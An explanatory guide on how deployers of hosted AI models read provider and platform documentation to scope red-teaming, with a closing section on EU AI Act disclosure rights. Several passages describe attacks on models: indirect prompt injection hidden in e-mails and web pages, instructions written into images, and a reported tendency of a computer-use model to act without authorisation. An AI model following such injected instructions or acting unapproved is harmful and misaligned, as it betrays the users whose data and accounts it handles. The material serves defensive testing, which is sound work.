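# Using AI providers' documentation to decide what a deployer should red-team

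## Why a tested model still needs testing in its application

Many companies that offer an AI assistant did not train the model behind it. Their software sends text to another organisation's model, then displays or acts on the text that comes back. The organisation that develops such a general-purpose model (a *foundation model*) and supplies it to others is the *provider*. The organisation that builds or runs a product on the model is the *deployer*. Deployers often reach the model through a *platform*, a cloud service that hosts it and may add its own filters, terms and documents, as Microsoft's Foundry service does with OpenAI's models. The whole product is the *application*, which includes the model, the deployer's instructions, the data the model can read, the tools it can operate (to send an e-mail or look up a customer's record, for example), the filters, the interface and the people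 who use the product.

One company can hold all of these roles. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an image generator, MAI-Image-2, that the company developed, sells to customers through Foundry and builds into its Bing Image Creator. A hospital or an insurer that builds a chatbot on a hosted model is in a weaker position because it had no part in the training and may never see the model without the platform's filters. It learns what others have tested mainly from documents such as system cards (a provider's reports on a model's risks and tests) and transparency notes (Microsoft's explanations for customers of how an AI service works). It then has to decide which tests to run itself.

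### Three layers that a tester can attack

| Layer | What the tester attacks | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The model without outside filters | Filters, the deployer's instructions, data, tools and users |
| The model with safeguards | The model behind the provider's or platform's filters | The deployer's instructions, data, tools and users |
| The finished application | The product as users and outsiders meet it | Which component caused a failure, unless the tester also tries the components separately |

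A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm. Providers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, so even "the model alone" has some protection. Other safeguards, such as content filters and human approval of risky actions, are outside the model.

Microsoft tested its first image model, MAI-Image-1, at each of these layers in turn. The team first used adversarial prompts on the raw model, which produced a limited set of harmful pictures. It then switched on classifiers that screen both the request and the finished image, and ran its own adversarial prompts. A small remainder of mostly mild or ambiguous cases still got through, so the team added more detectors for them. A separate child-safety review found that a harmless request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, even though the request hadn't asked for them.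 The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some innocent images. Before MAI-Image-2 went on public preview in Foundry, Microsoft evaluated it again and tightened the filtering of imagery involving children. The teams that put the models into consumer products added their own system-level instructions and automated judges of the output.

The case study gives no failure rates, so it cannot show how much each layer contributed. It does show that a test result from one layer may not hold at another. A harmful picture from the raw model may never reach a user of Bing Image Creator, and a good result with one set of filters is weak evidence that the same model will do well with another.

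### Red teaming and measurement

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams attack classified computer systems to find their weaknesses.

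In AI, *red teaming* means deliberately probing a system for harmful or insecure behaviour, by hand or with automated attacks. Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?* asks testers to play ordinary users as well as attackers, because a chatbot can respond harmfully to an innocent question. The page also warns that generative models are probabilistic, so testers have to repeat prompts because one that fails the first time may succeed the next.

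Unlike red-teaming, *measurement* estimates how often a known failure occurs on a defined set of inputs. If a tester spends two days on an insurer's chatbot and collects twelve alarming transcripts, they prove that the failures are possible. They don't provide a failure rate, because the tester chose prompts that seemed likely to cause failures and pursued the most promising ones. Twelve divided by the number of prompts would depend mostly on the tester's skill and patience.

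Whether a tester finds a failure is a poor guide to how often it occurs. If a prompt produces a bad answer once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, a tester who sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The transcript of that failure will look just as bad as one from a prompt that fails every time. Conversely, a tester who holds a hundred conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand, but an application with 10,000 such conversations a day would produce around ten of these failures daily.

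A usable *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that succeed, therefore requires several things to be fixed in advance, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Testers must define what counts as success, which harmful goals the attempts should represent and in what proportions, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the attacker's knowledge and resources. They also need a rule for combining attempts, since the rate of success on the first try and the rate of at least one success in fifty tries are different quantities. Finally, a human or automated judge has to decide whether each case is a success, and the judge can be wrong. The rate changes if any of these change, even if the system under test stays the same.

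Red teaming and counting failures still depend on each other. Testers can't count a type of failure they haven't thought of, and they use red teaming to find out which types to count.

### What Microsoft asks its customers to test

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* is a guide for companies that build on language models, including those the company hosts. Microsoft states there that it has red-teamed its hosted OpenAI models and put content filters and other safeguards around them. It tells customers to red-team anyway, because "the context of each LLM application will be unique". It gives three purposes for the customer's own work:

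- to test the base model and find gaps in the existing safety systems, given the context of the application
- to find and fix shortcomings in the default filters and other mitigations
- to report failures back so that someone can make improvements.

The guide then recommends testing the base model with its safety system in place, usually through an API endpoint (the connection by which one program calls another), and testing the application itself, preferably through the interface that real users will see. Microsoft advises testing before and after the customer adds mitigations, since only that comparison shows whether the mitigations have any effect. If testers used an endpoint other than the live product's, they should say so in their report and consider repeating the tests on the live one.

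The recommended sequence starts with open-ended testing, in which testers explore without a list of harms so that expectations don't limit what they find. Their findings become a list of harms with definitions and examples, which later rounds use and add to. The severity of a harm and the contexts in which it is likely to surface help determine which harms to test first. The testers should include people with security experience, ordinary users not involved in development, and experts in the field the product serves (Microsoft's example is medical experts for a chatbot that helps health care providers). They record the date, the input, the output and, if available, an identifier for reproducing the case.

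According to the guide, readers must not treat individual examples as a metric of how pervasive a harm is. Microsoft recommends an initial round of manual red teaming, followed by systematic measurement.

This is sound advice. Microsoft says that it has done its own testing and that customers should test too, but it gives no method for working out what its testing leaves for them to do. A customer who follows the guide exactly starts with the base model, where the provider and the platform have already done most of their work, and may have little time left to test the application once it is ready.

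### What goes wrong outside the model

A vendor has an interest in telling customers that safety is partly the customer's job, so the experience of Microsoft's own red team is better evidence that applications need separate tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on more than 80 operations against more than 100 products through October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the products were therefore something other than a bare model.

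Those figures count products tested, not failures. The paper doesn't tally failures by layer. Four of its five case studies describe a weakness in the model, and the fifth describes a flaw in the application around it.

The application flaw was in a service that used generative AI to process video. The service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. By uploading a malicious video file, an attacker could reach internal resources and gain higher privileges. Even the most thorough red teaming of the model would have missed this, because the attack went through the software that handled the file. The paper also discusses a side channel in token lengths, which lets an eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted reply infer some of its content from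 the sizes of the pieces in which the service sends it. Fixing this also requires a change to the service, in how it transmits text.

Even where the weakness was in the model, how much it mattered depended on the application. In one of the case studies, the team wrote malicious instructions across a picture, and a model that reads images then gave advice on identity theft that it would otherwise have refused. An application that accepts no images is not exposed to that attack. In another case study, the team automated a scam by combining a language model and persuasion tactics with speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, and this combination made the scam workable by telephone.

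Microsoft has since published figures that bear slightly more directly on how many faults lie outside the model. It reports that more than 600 submissions to its security response centre became full AI safety or security cases in 2025. Information disclosure accounted for 21.3% of cases, elevation of privilege for 5.6% and remote code execution for 5.0%. What the company calls AI-derived harm accounted for 13.0%, and it classed 28.0% as no vulnerability. The first three categories are familiar from ordinary software security, and they require a system with data to leak or privileges to steal. But the categories describe impact rather than cause. Tricking the model can lead to a data leak, so these figures don't show how many of the faults lay outside the model.

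Applications also differ in what counts as a failure. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that material fit for a novelist's brainstorming tool may be unfit for a tool that teaches children mathematics. A provider testing a general-purpose model has to choose one or a few standards, which may not match those of either product. Microsoft, in a summary of its red team's paper, notes that the same model may serve as a creative-writing assistant or summarise patient records, and that an invented detail is likely to hurt someone only in the second use.

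Wang and colleagues also cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which looked at models and ignored the context of deployment. Majumdar and colleagues make the same complaint about AI red teaming in general. Both are position papers, and neither measures how much risk this neglect creates. Still, they suggest that a deployer will tend to find the most published results on the model and the fewest on whatever the deployer has added.

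### Two ways to get the scope wrong

The *scope* of a red-teaming exercise is the written decision on which risks, components, attackers and configurations the testers will cover, and how thoroughly. A deployer who uses provider documents to set the scope can get it wrong in two ways.

One mistake is to repeat tests that the provider has done better. A company might have two weeks to test an assistant that answers staff questions about pensions and holidays, and its testers might spend the first week trying to get instructions for a chemical weapon. Microsoft says that over the past year it worked with eight firms and government research institutes with deep expertise in high-severity risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The company's testers could not tell a working synthesis from a plausible-looking one, so they would learn little whether the model refused or answered.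 A handful of prompts would be enough to confirm that the model still refuses such requests inside the assistant.

A deployer can also go wrong by trusting tests that do not cover the application. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* gives the example of a copilot that summarises a user's e-mail. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the copilot. This is an *indirect prompt injection*, an attack placed in material the model reads rather than in what the user types. A provider's report that the model refuses nearly every harmful request from users may be accurate, but it does not cover this attack, because the user has only asked for a summary. Whether the attack works, and how much harm it does, depends on how the copilot separates mail from instructions and on what it can do without the user's approval, such as opening links or forwarding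 and deleting messages.

Repeated testing is easier to notice than misplaced trust, because the hours it takes will eventually show up in the budget, while misplaced trust has no visible effect until an incident. The two errors also tend to occur together, since every day spent re-testing the model is a day less for testing the mailbox, the tools and the filters.

A deployer can avoid both by working in order. It collects the documents that the provider and the platform publish for the exact model and service it uses, and asks for whatever is missing. It reads the reported tests to learn what the testers attacked, at which layer, with which safeguards on, and how they judged success. It then compares those conditions with its own application and decides whether each result is still good evidence. It ranks the gaps by the harm they could lead to and uses them to set the scope of its red-teaming.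 The deployer tests within the provider's rules, measures how often failures occur where frequency matters, and revisits the scope when the model, instructions, data, tools or filters change.

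## What the provider's documents tell a tester

A deployer that runs an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, needs documents from at least two companies. OpenAI publishes the system card, while Microsoft writes the transparency note, the filter documentation and a further set of terms. In its overview of Foundry models, Microsoft makes customers responsible for reviewing the descriptions in its model catalogue, the providers' model cards and "other relevant documentation". Customers have to work out which documents are relevant, but there are usually seven kinds.

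### The documents to collect

| Document | What it usually contains | What to extract | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The provider's account of a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards at release | Each risk tested, the model version, the safeguards in place, the definition of a failure | The platform's filters, the deployer's data and tools, enough method to repeat the tests |
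| Model card | A shorter sheet on one model, with benchmark scores, languages and licence | Version, languages, safety benchmarks | A statement of intended use precise enough to test against |
| Transparency note | The platform's account of how a service works, its intended uses and its limits | Every warning, and the model it concerns | Failure rates, test methods, dates |
| Usage policy | Uses that the provider or platform forbids or restricts | Whether the policy permits the application, and any rules on testing | Evidence that the model refuses the forbidden uses |
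| Filter documentation | Harm categories, severity levels, default thresholds, languages | The thresholds in force on the application's own connection | How often the filter misses harmful content or blocks harmless content |
| Change log | Releases, retirements and larger documentation changes, by date | Anything later than the last round of tests | Small edits and unannounced changes in behaviour |
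| Outside evaluator's report | A test by a government institute, university or private laboratory, often of a single risk | Version, the evaluator's level of access, safeguards on or off | Most other risks, and the finished application |

More than one usage policy can apply to a model. A customer that runs Grok on Azure accepts xAI's acceptable use policy as well as Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce its policy. Microsoft also restricts some models to customers who meet its eligibility criteria. These policies matter to a tester because a provider that discourages a use may never have checked whether the model is fit for it.

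Filter documentation is easy to misread. Microsoft says that, by default, the filters on OpenAI's text models in Azure block hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content that they grade medium or high, in both the request and the answer. OpenAI's image generators have the same default. However, for models deployed from the wider catalogue through what it calls serverless connections, Microsoft gives a default of medium for text and low for images, and says that some model types have no content filtering available.

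The names of settings can mislead. Microsoft's page on severity levels describes the "Low" threshold as the least restrictive and "High" as the most restrictive. By Microsoft's own definitions the reverse is true, because "Low" flags everything from mild material upwards and "High" flags only the worst. A deployer who chose "High" to be strict would let mild and moderate material through. Testers can check how the thresholds work in a few minutes by sending prompts of increasing severity, because a blocked request returns a content-filter error and the category that triggered it.

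A change log can leave out changes that matter to a tester. Microsoft's monthly log for Azure OpenAI covers releases and "major documentation updates", but a tester can't count on it to record a paragraph added to an existing page or a change in how a deployed model behaves. In an April post on Microsoft's support forum, *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with...*, Xinyu He (2026) reported that a working application had begun to refuse even the message "hi", although nobody had changed its code or instructions. One report doesn't establish the cause, which might have been a filter, the model or a plain fault. It is still a reason to run the same small set of prompts regularly, whatever the change log contains.

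### Four warnings in Microsoft's transparency note

Microsoft counted 33 transparency notes in its 2024 report, all published since 2019. The one for Azure OpenAI covers models from GPT-3 to the GPT-5 series and is undated. The version online on 22 April 2026 contains a caution about GPT-5.4. Microsoft probably added it in March or April, because the *gpt-5.4-pro* entry in its catalogue gives that model a version date of 5 March 2026.

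A day after that version, Microsoft (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 would reach Foundry on 24 April. The April text came too early to include any warning specific to that model, so a deployer using GPT-5.5 or a later model has to check the live page. The deployer should also save a dated copy, since it can't tell from an undated page whether the text has been edited. Titles also change, which can make old versions hard to find. Microsoft's current note on Foundry's safety evaluations, for example, was previously titled *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations*.

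The most specific warning in the April text is about GPT-5.4. Microsoft tells customers that, compared with previous versions, the model poses "an elevated risk" of producing explicit content, and of producing harmful content when it summarises. Microsoft recommends that customers evaluate the filter settings on their production systems before launch and monitor the output afterwards. It doesn't give a failure rate, name the versions it compared, or say whether the filters were on during the comparison.

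A housing association that summarises tenants' complaints can still build a test from this. Its testers would collect letters that describe threats, assaults or sexual harassment, have the application summarise each one several times, and look for summaries that add or intensify harmful material. They would then run the same letters through the association's previous model. The letters may also reveal that the application wrongly blocks some complaints, because the default filter screens the model's input as well as its output. A tenant's account of an assault might trigger an error and never reach a caseworker.

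Microsoft notes that its newer hosted models are more likely to tone down a harmful answer than to refuse. Counting refusals would therefore be a poor way to score these runs, so someone has to read the summaries.

Microsoft's warnings on computer use concern a preview model that receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard commands. Microsoft warns that malicious or confusing instructions on a web page or desktop may cause the model to execute unintended commands, and that it sometimes takes actions, such as sending a message, without explicit authorisation. To test for indirect prompt injection, testers hide an instruction in a page that the assistant has to visit, then watch whether it downloads a file, gives away a dummy password or pays a mock invoice. To test for unauthorised actions when there is no attack, they set vague but innocent tasks and count the actions that the user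 hadn't approved. Microsoft recommends evaluating the tool only in isolated containers without sensitive data or credentials, so testers will need dummy accounts.

Azure's default filters don't remove the need for the staged attack, because the default list includes injection attacks in the user's prompt but not indirect ones.

A deployer could also overlook these warnings because Microsoft attached them to the preview model, and the version of it that Microsoft lists by region dates from March 2025. Microsoft announced GPT-5.5 with "improved computer-use accuracy". A model can get better at clicking the right button without getting better at ignoring a malicious instruction on the screen, so a deployer that gives GPT-5.5 control of a browser should run the same two tests.

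The note covers language briefly. OpenAI trained its models mainly on English text, and Microsoft states that other languages "will experience worse performance", as may less common varieties of English. The note gives no figures by language. It treats the issue as one of quality of service, so a reader can't tell whether the model also refuses harmful requests less reliably in those languages and varieties.

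Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Microsoft still gave this list in August 2026, and it doesn't include Polish. A clinic in Kraków would therefore have a model that works less well in Polish, with filters that Microsoft doesn't claim to have tested in that language.

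Automated testing may also be less reliable in Polish. Microsoft offers a service in Foundry that attacks an application and grades its replies with GPT-4o models, and describes it as best suited to English. When the company compared the automated grader with human labellers, it used only English samples, each a single exchange. The clinic's test therefore sends matched English and Polish prompts through the same application and has Polish speakers judge the replies. The comparison should include harmless medical questions, because an inaccurate filter can block those too.

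The fourth passage matters only to deployers that fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. Microsoft warns that the model may pick up stereotypes or errors from the examples, lose some of its general ability, become harder to explain, or repeat its training data word for word. Repetition is the simplest to test. Before training, the deployer adds a few invented customer records to the examples. Afterwards, testers type the start of each record and see whether the model completes it. They should also run the model without its usual system message (the deployer's standing instructions), because Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may then revert to the base model's behaviour.

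Microsoft evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful content at thresholds that customers can't change. But its list of risks doesn't cover whether fine-tuning weakens the refusals that the provider trained into the model. A tester can find out by sending the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning.

### The platform between provider and deployer

Microsoft refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for much of the detail behind its warnings. The note does so in six places, on capabilities, intended uses, limitations and good practice. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* also tells GPT-4 customers to read the system card as well as the note, to learn what safety challenges the model presents and what OpenAI did about them. The newest system card that the April note names for a reasoning model is GPT-5's. Microsoft names none for GPT-5.4,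 the model with the caution, so a deployer that wants to know the basis for the caution must look for the card on its own and may find that OpenAI tested something else.

Microsoft says in its note on Foundry's safety evaluations that it has evaluated the models Azure sells directly, including OpenAI's, against its own responsible AI standards. It has not evaluated the other models in the catalogue, which come from partners and the community and which it classes as "Non-Microsoft Products". These include Anthropic's models and open models from the Hugging Face hub. A deployer that switches from GPT-5.4 to one of Anthropic's Claude models in the same catalogue therefore loses Microsoft's evaluation. How much it loses is hard to judge, because Microsoft's statement includes no scores or list of tests.

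A model that Azure sells directly may also lack a full description. Aspire, a toolkit for software developers, reproduces the catalogue text for text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers for search. Under key use cases, the entry reads "The provider has not supplied this information."

The provider and the platform can also describe different configurations under one model name. Suppose OpenAI reports how often a model produced harmful answers behind OpenAI's safeguards. On Azure, the same model runs behind Microsoft's filters and abuse detection, so the rate there may be higher or lower. Microsoft's filter documentation describes default settings, which the deployer may have changed. If the deployer quotes OpenAI's rate alongside Microsoft's list of filters, it describes a system that nobody tested.

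Documents from a single company can also appear to conflict. Microsoft states on its page about defaults that "all safety policies are configurable", but its transparency note mentions safeguards, such as those against biosecurity content, that customers must not try to circumvent. Both statements can be true if customers' settings don't control every protection, and a tester who has read only one of the pages could easily attribute a refusal to the wrong component. Retirement dates can also differ between companies that offer the same model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is computer-use-preview retiring with no replacement?*, one user complained that Microsoft had shut off models that OpenAI still offered. This is only one customer's account, but a deployer should in any case use the retirement date from the company that serves its model.

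### How complete the documents are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta, averaged 36.

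Scores from different years are only loosely comparable because the team rewrote many indicators and added companies. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, because OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Scores also depend on effort, as companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better. Microsoft isn't among the 13 companies scored, so the index doesn't measure how well a platform passes information on.

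For a tester, the findings on evaluations matter more than the totals. Companies tend to disclose that they evaluated capabilities and risks, but they disclose much less about their methods, often too little for an outsider to reproduce a test. Only some let third parties assess a model before release. According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test material, and a model may do well on a test only because the questions were in its training data. A deployer reading a typical system card will therefore learn that the provider tested for a risk, but not how.

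Companies disclose less once they turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks through software tools with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio. It used public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with the developers. There was no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, compared with 227 of the 1,350 entries in the whole index. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

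A blank in this index doesn't prove that an agent went untested. The annotators ran no tests, and they recorded facts about the agent but not about its underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which have their own documents. A developer may also have tested its agent and published nothing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so readers can't tell from a blank whether the developer skipped testing or just didn't document it. A customer can ask the developer, but what it can insist on depends on its contract and the law.

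### Flaws need a stated purpose

Longer documents wouldn't fill every gap. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) argues that model cards lack something more basic than test results, a statement of what the model is for. The paper considers whether WildGuard, a safety system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), could replace the human moderators of English-language social media in South Africa. WildGuard's published benchmark scores aren't enough to decide this, because they come from datasets built with no particular use in mind.

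Security researchers report vulnerabilities one at a time, which works poorly for language models. A model that correctly refuses 99% of the prompts that would otherwise produce toxic text can still produce billions of toxic answers, too many to report separately when they share one underlying cause. Policy makers were therefore considering a broader term, the *flaw*, meaning unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". McGregor and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a language model can't have a flaw if its card defines no intent or scope. Any task it fails at was the user's choice, so there is no stated purpose to report the failure against.

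McGregor and colleagues' Digital Safety Research Institute and Ai2 set out to supply the missing section at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. They planned to add documented use cases to the card for Ai2's open language model, OLMo, combined with WildGuard. Attendees would then look for behaviour that contradicted the card. The organisers couldn't list every use, so the institute proposed starting with uses likely to have many users and to cause severe harm. It would continue until the lists of claimed and disclaimed uses covered most of what people would do with the model. McGregor and colleagues wrote their article before the flaw reports were in, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how well it worked.

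Microsoft's transparency note partly meets the objection because it lists intended uses. One is answering questions from trusted source documents, and Microsoft specifies that such an application "doesn't generate answers ungrounded in trusted source documentation", which testers can check. Microsoft also advises against open-ended generation of content and against uses that could affect someone's access to credit, healthcare or insurance. But it describes the list of intended uses as incomplete, and warns elsewhere that the models may misrepresent even a trusted source. If a deployer's assistant invents a clause in a tenancy agreement and the deployer cites the intended use, Microsoft can cite that warning in response.

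The deployer can avoid that argument by writing the statement for its own application. A sentence such as "answers tenants' questions about repairs from the current handbook, and passes anything else to a person" gives testers a standard to test the finished product against, even if no upstream document provides one.

### A one-page extraction template

The useful claims in these documents are scattered and mixed with general advice. A tester who copies them into six fields is less likely to pair a result from one configuration with a safeguard from another.

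| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | One finding or warning, without paraphrase that strengthens it |
| Version | Model name and dated version, or "not stated" |
| Configuration | Filters, instructions, tools and language during the test, or "not stated" |
| Date | Date of publication, or the date on which the deployer saved the page |
| Source | Company, document and heading |
| Gap | What the claim leaves open about this application |

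Five entries from Microsoft's documents might look like this:

| Claim | Version | Configuration | Date | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk of explicit content, and of harmful content in summaries | GPT-5.4, dated version not stated | Not stated | Saved 22 April 2026 | Microsoft, Azure OpenAI transparency note, technical limitations | No rate. Summarise difficult letters with the old and new models behind the live filters. |
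| May follow malicious instructions on screen or act without authorisation | Computer Use (Preview), dated version not stated | Not stated | Saved 22 April 2026 | Microsoft, same note, Computer Use risks | No rate, and no result for GPT-5.5. Hide instructions in test pages. |
| Text filters trained and tested in eight languages | Filter version not stated | Hate, sexual, violence and self-harm categories | August 2026 | Microsoft, Azure page on Content Safety | Polish missing. Compare matched Polish and English prompts. |
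| Fine-tuned models may repeat training data | All models that support fine-tuning | Not stated | Saved 22 April 2026 | Microsoft, same note, fine-tuning risks | Depends on the deployer's data. Insert invented records and try to extract them. |
| Default filters detect injection attacks in the user's prompt | Azure OpenAI text models | Default settings | Undated; add the date saved | Microsoft, default safety policies | No entry for instructions hidden in documents. Test with hostile attachments. |

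"Not stated" is a valid entry, and it should stay in the sheet until someone upstream supplies the fact. The provider or platform could fill some gaps from its own files, such as which earlier models Microsoft compared with GPT-5.4. Other gaps depend on the deployer's letters, users or tools, so writing to the provider or platform will not fill them.

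## What a deployer can require from the provider

A provider often knows the facts that a deployer has recorded as "not stated", such as whether the filters were on during a test. Whether the provider must share them depends on the applicable law, the application's purpose and the contract. The European Union's AI Act requires the most disclosure, but even under the Act a red team has to negotiate for most of what it needs.

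### What the EU AI Act guarantees

In the Act, a "deployer" is only an organisation that uses an AI system. A company that builds a system on someone else's model is a *downstream provider*, and model providers must give downstream providers their documentation. A hospital that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model can therefore ask OpenAI for the documentation, but if it buys a finished chatbot, it has to ask the company that built it. Fine-tuning rarely changes this because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

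Under the law as amended to July 2026, which is given on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, model providers must write separate documentation for the authorities and for downstream providers. The authorities can request technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results, and Annex XI lists its contents. Downstream providers get a shorter set, and Annex XII lists the minimum it must contain.

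The second section of Annex XI covers models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total computation). The provider of such a model must describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail, along with any internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming. Annex XI gives downstream providers no right to see any of this. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven items, none of which requires test results.

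| Annex XII item | What a tester learns | What the item leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Whether the provider expects this use | How the model fails at those tasks |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Which uses the provider forbids | How often the model refuses them |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | Which release it is and where it is available | Whether the tests covered each channel |
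| 1(d) Interaction with outside hardware or software | What the model can connect to | Attacks through those connections |
| 1(e) Versions of related software | Which components to check for known flaws | Security tests of those components |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | The model's design and size | How the model behaves |
| 1(g) Types and format of input and output | Possible routes for an attack, such as images | Which routes the provider attacked |
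| 1(h) Licence | What the deployer may do with the model | How the model behaves |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration, such as instructions for use | The recommended set-up | Whether the provider tested that set-up |
| 2(b) Formats and maximum size of input and output | How long a hostile document can be | Whether safeguards hold over long inputs |
| 2(c) Data used for training, testing and validation | The type and origin of the data | The model's scores on the data |

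A provider could complete all eleven items without disclosing any failures. Item 2(c) comes closest to requiring such disclosure because it mentions testing, but it covers where the data came from and how the provider curated it.

Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) also requires documentation that lets downstream providers gain "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and comply with their own duties under the Act. A deployer can argue that a known weakness to instructions hidden in documents is a limitation, and that understanding it well requires knowing roughly how often the attack works. The provider can reply that a general warning is enough, or that the success rate is a trade secret, which the same clause protects.

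The Commission's FAQ does little to support this argument, because its list of what downstream documentation includes follows Annex XII and doesn't mention test results. But the FAQ says that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The deployer has the strongest case when it can name one of its own duties that it can't meet without the missing fact.

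Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. For other models, the duties have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to document models already on the market when the duties began. If a provider sends nothing, Article 89 of the Act lets a downstream provider complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

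### The Code of Practice and its 14-day deadline

Model providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to publishing contact details for documentation requests and to giving downstream providers the necessary documents and clarifications within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. A deployer should check the Commission's list of signatories before quoting the deadline, because Meta declined to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

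Signatories record the facts in a standard Model Documentation Form, which covers licensing, the model's name and version, technical specifications, intended uses, integration, training methods, datasets and energy use. The institute's list of categories doesn't include evaluation results or red teaming. The form is also for regulators, so a downstream provider shouldn't expect to receive every completed entry.

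A fuller record exists for the largest models. The Act requires their providers to carry out and document adversarial testing, and signatories must send the AI Office a safety and security report before release, including details of external evaluations. Signatories publish summaries of these reports only where necessary to reduce risk. A deployer using one of these models can ask for specific facts from the record without first asking whether the provider did any adversarial testing.

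### Stronger rights for high-risk systems

The Act classifies some uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a model for it must sign a written agreement. According to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the agreement must specify "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the high-risk provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The supplier of an open model without systemic risk can therefore be exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53 and still be bound by Article 25(4).

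These rights aren't yet in force. The amending regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, applies Article 25 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It also names AI models explicitly in Article 25(4) and adds fines for breaking that paragraph.

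The provision most useful to a red team is Article 25(2), which now requires an AI system's original provider to help a new provider by disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving targeted access for testing. An organisation is owed this help only if it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. That happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider can avoid the duty by stating clearly that its system is not for high-risk use, so a deployer should look for that statement before it starts building.

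The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25(4), but it hadn't done so when Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues wrote *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

The deployer may also have no contract with the company that trained the model. For example, a customer that reaches a model through a cloud platform usually has a contract with the platform. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers two solutions. The builder of a high-risk system could sign a separate agreement with every supplier, which seems closer to the wording of Article 25(4). Or each company could deal only with its direct supplier, which would collect information from the companies further up the chain. Schnurr prefers the second because a builder may not even know who all its suppliers are, but concedes that Article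 25(4) contains almost nothing about what the more distant companies would owe.

Schnurr also recommends that suppliers should have duties under Article 25(4) only if they have a direct contract with the builder concerning the high-risk system. A search engine company would then not have to sign an agreement with every developer whose AI agent sends it a query, and a model provider that sells only through a platform could refer the builder back to the platform. Schnurr's paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, both of which gave the project support or input. The centre says its members bear no responsibility for the contents, but the recommendation, which is not law, would suit large suppliers.

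By his test, a builder may request only information that is necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and a supplier may decline broad or speculative questions. The more a component affects the risk of the whole system, the more the builder may reasonably ask about it. A builder could therefore ask many more questions about a model that scores job applicants than about a tool that converts their CVs to plain text.

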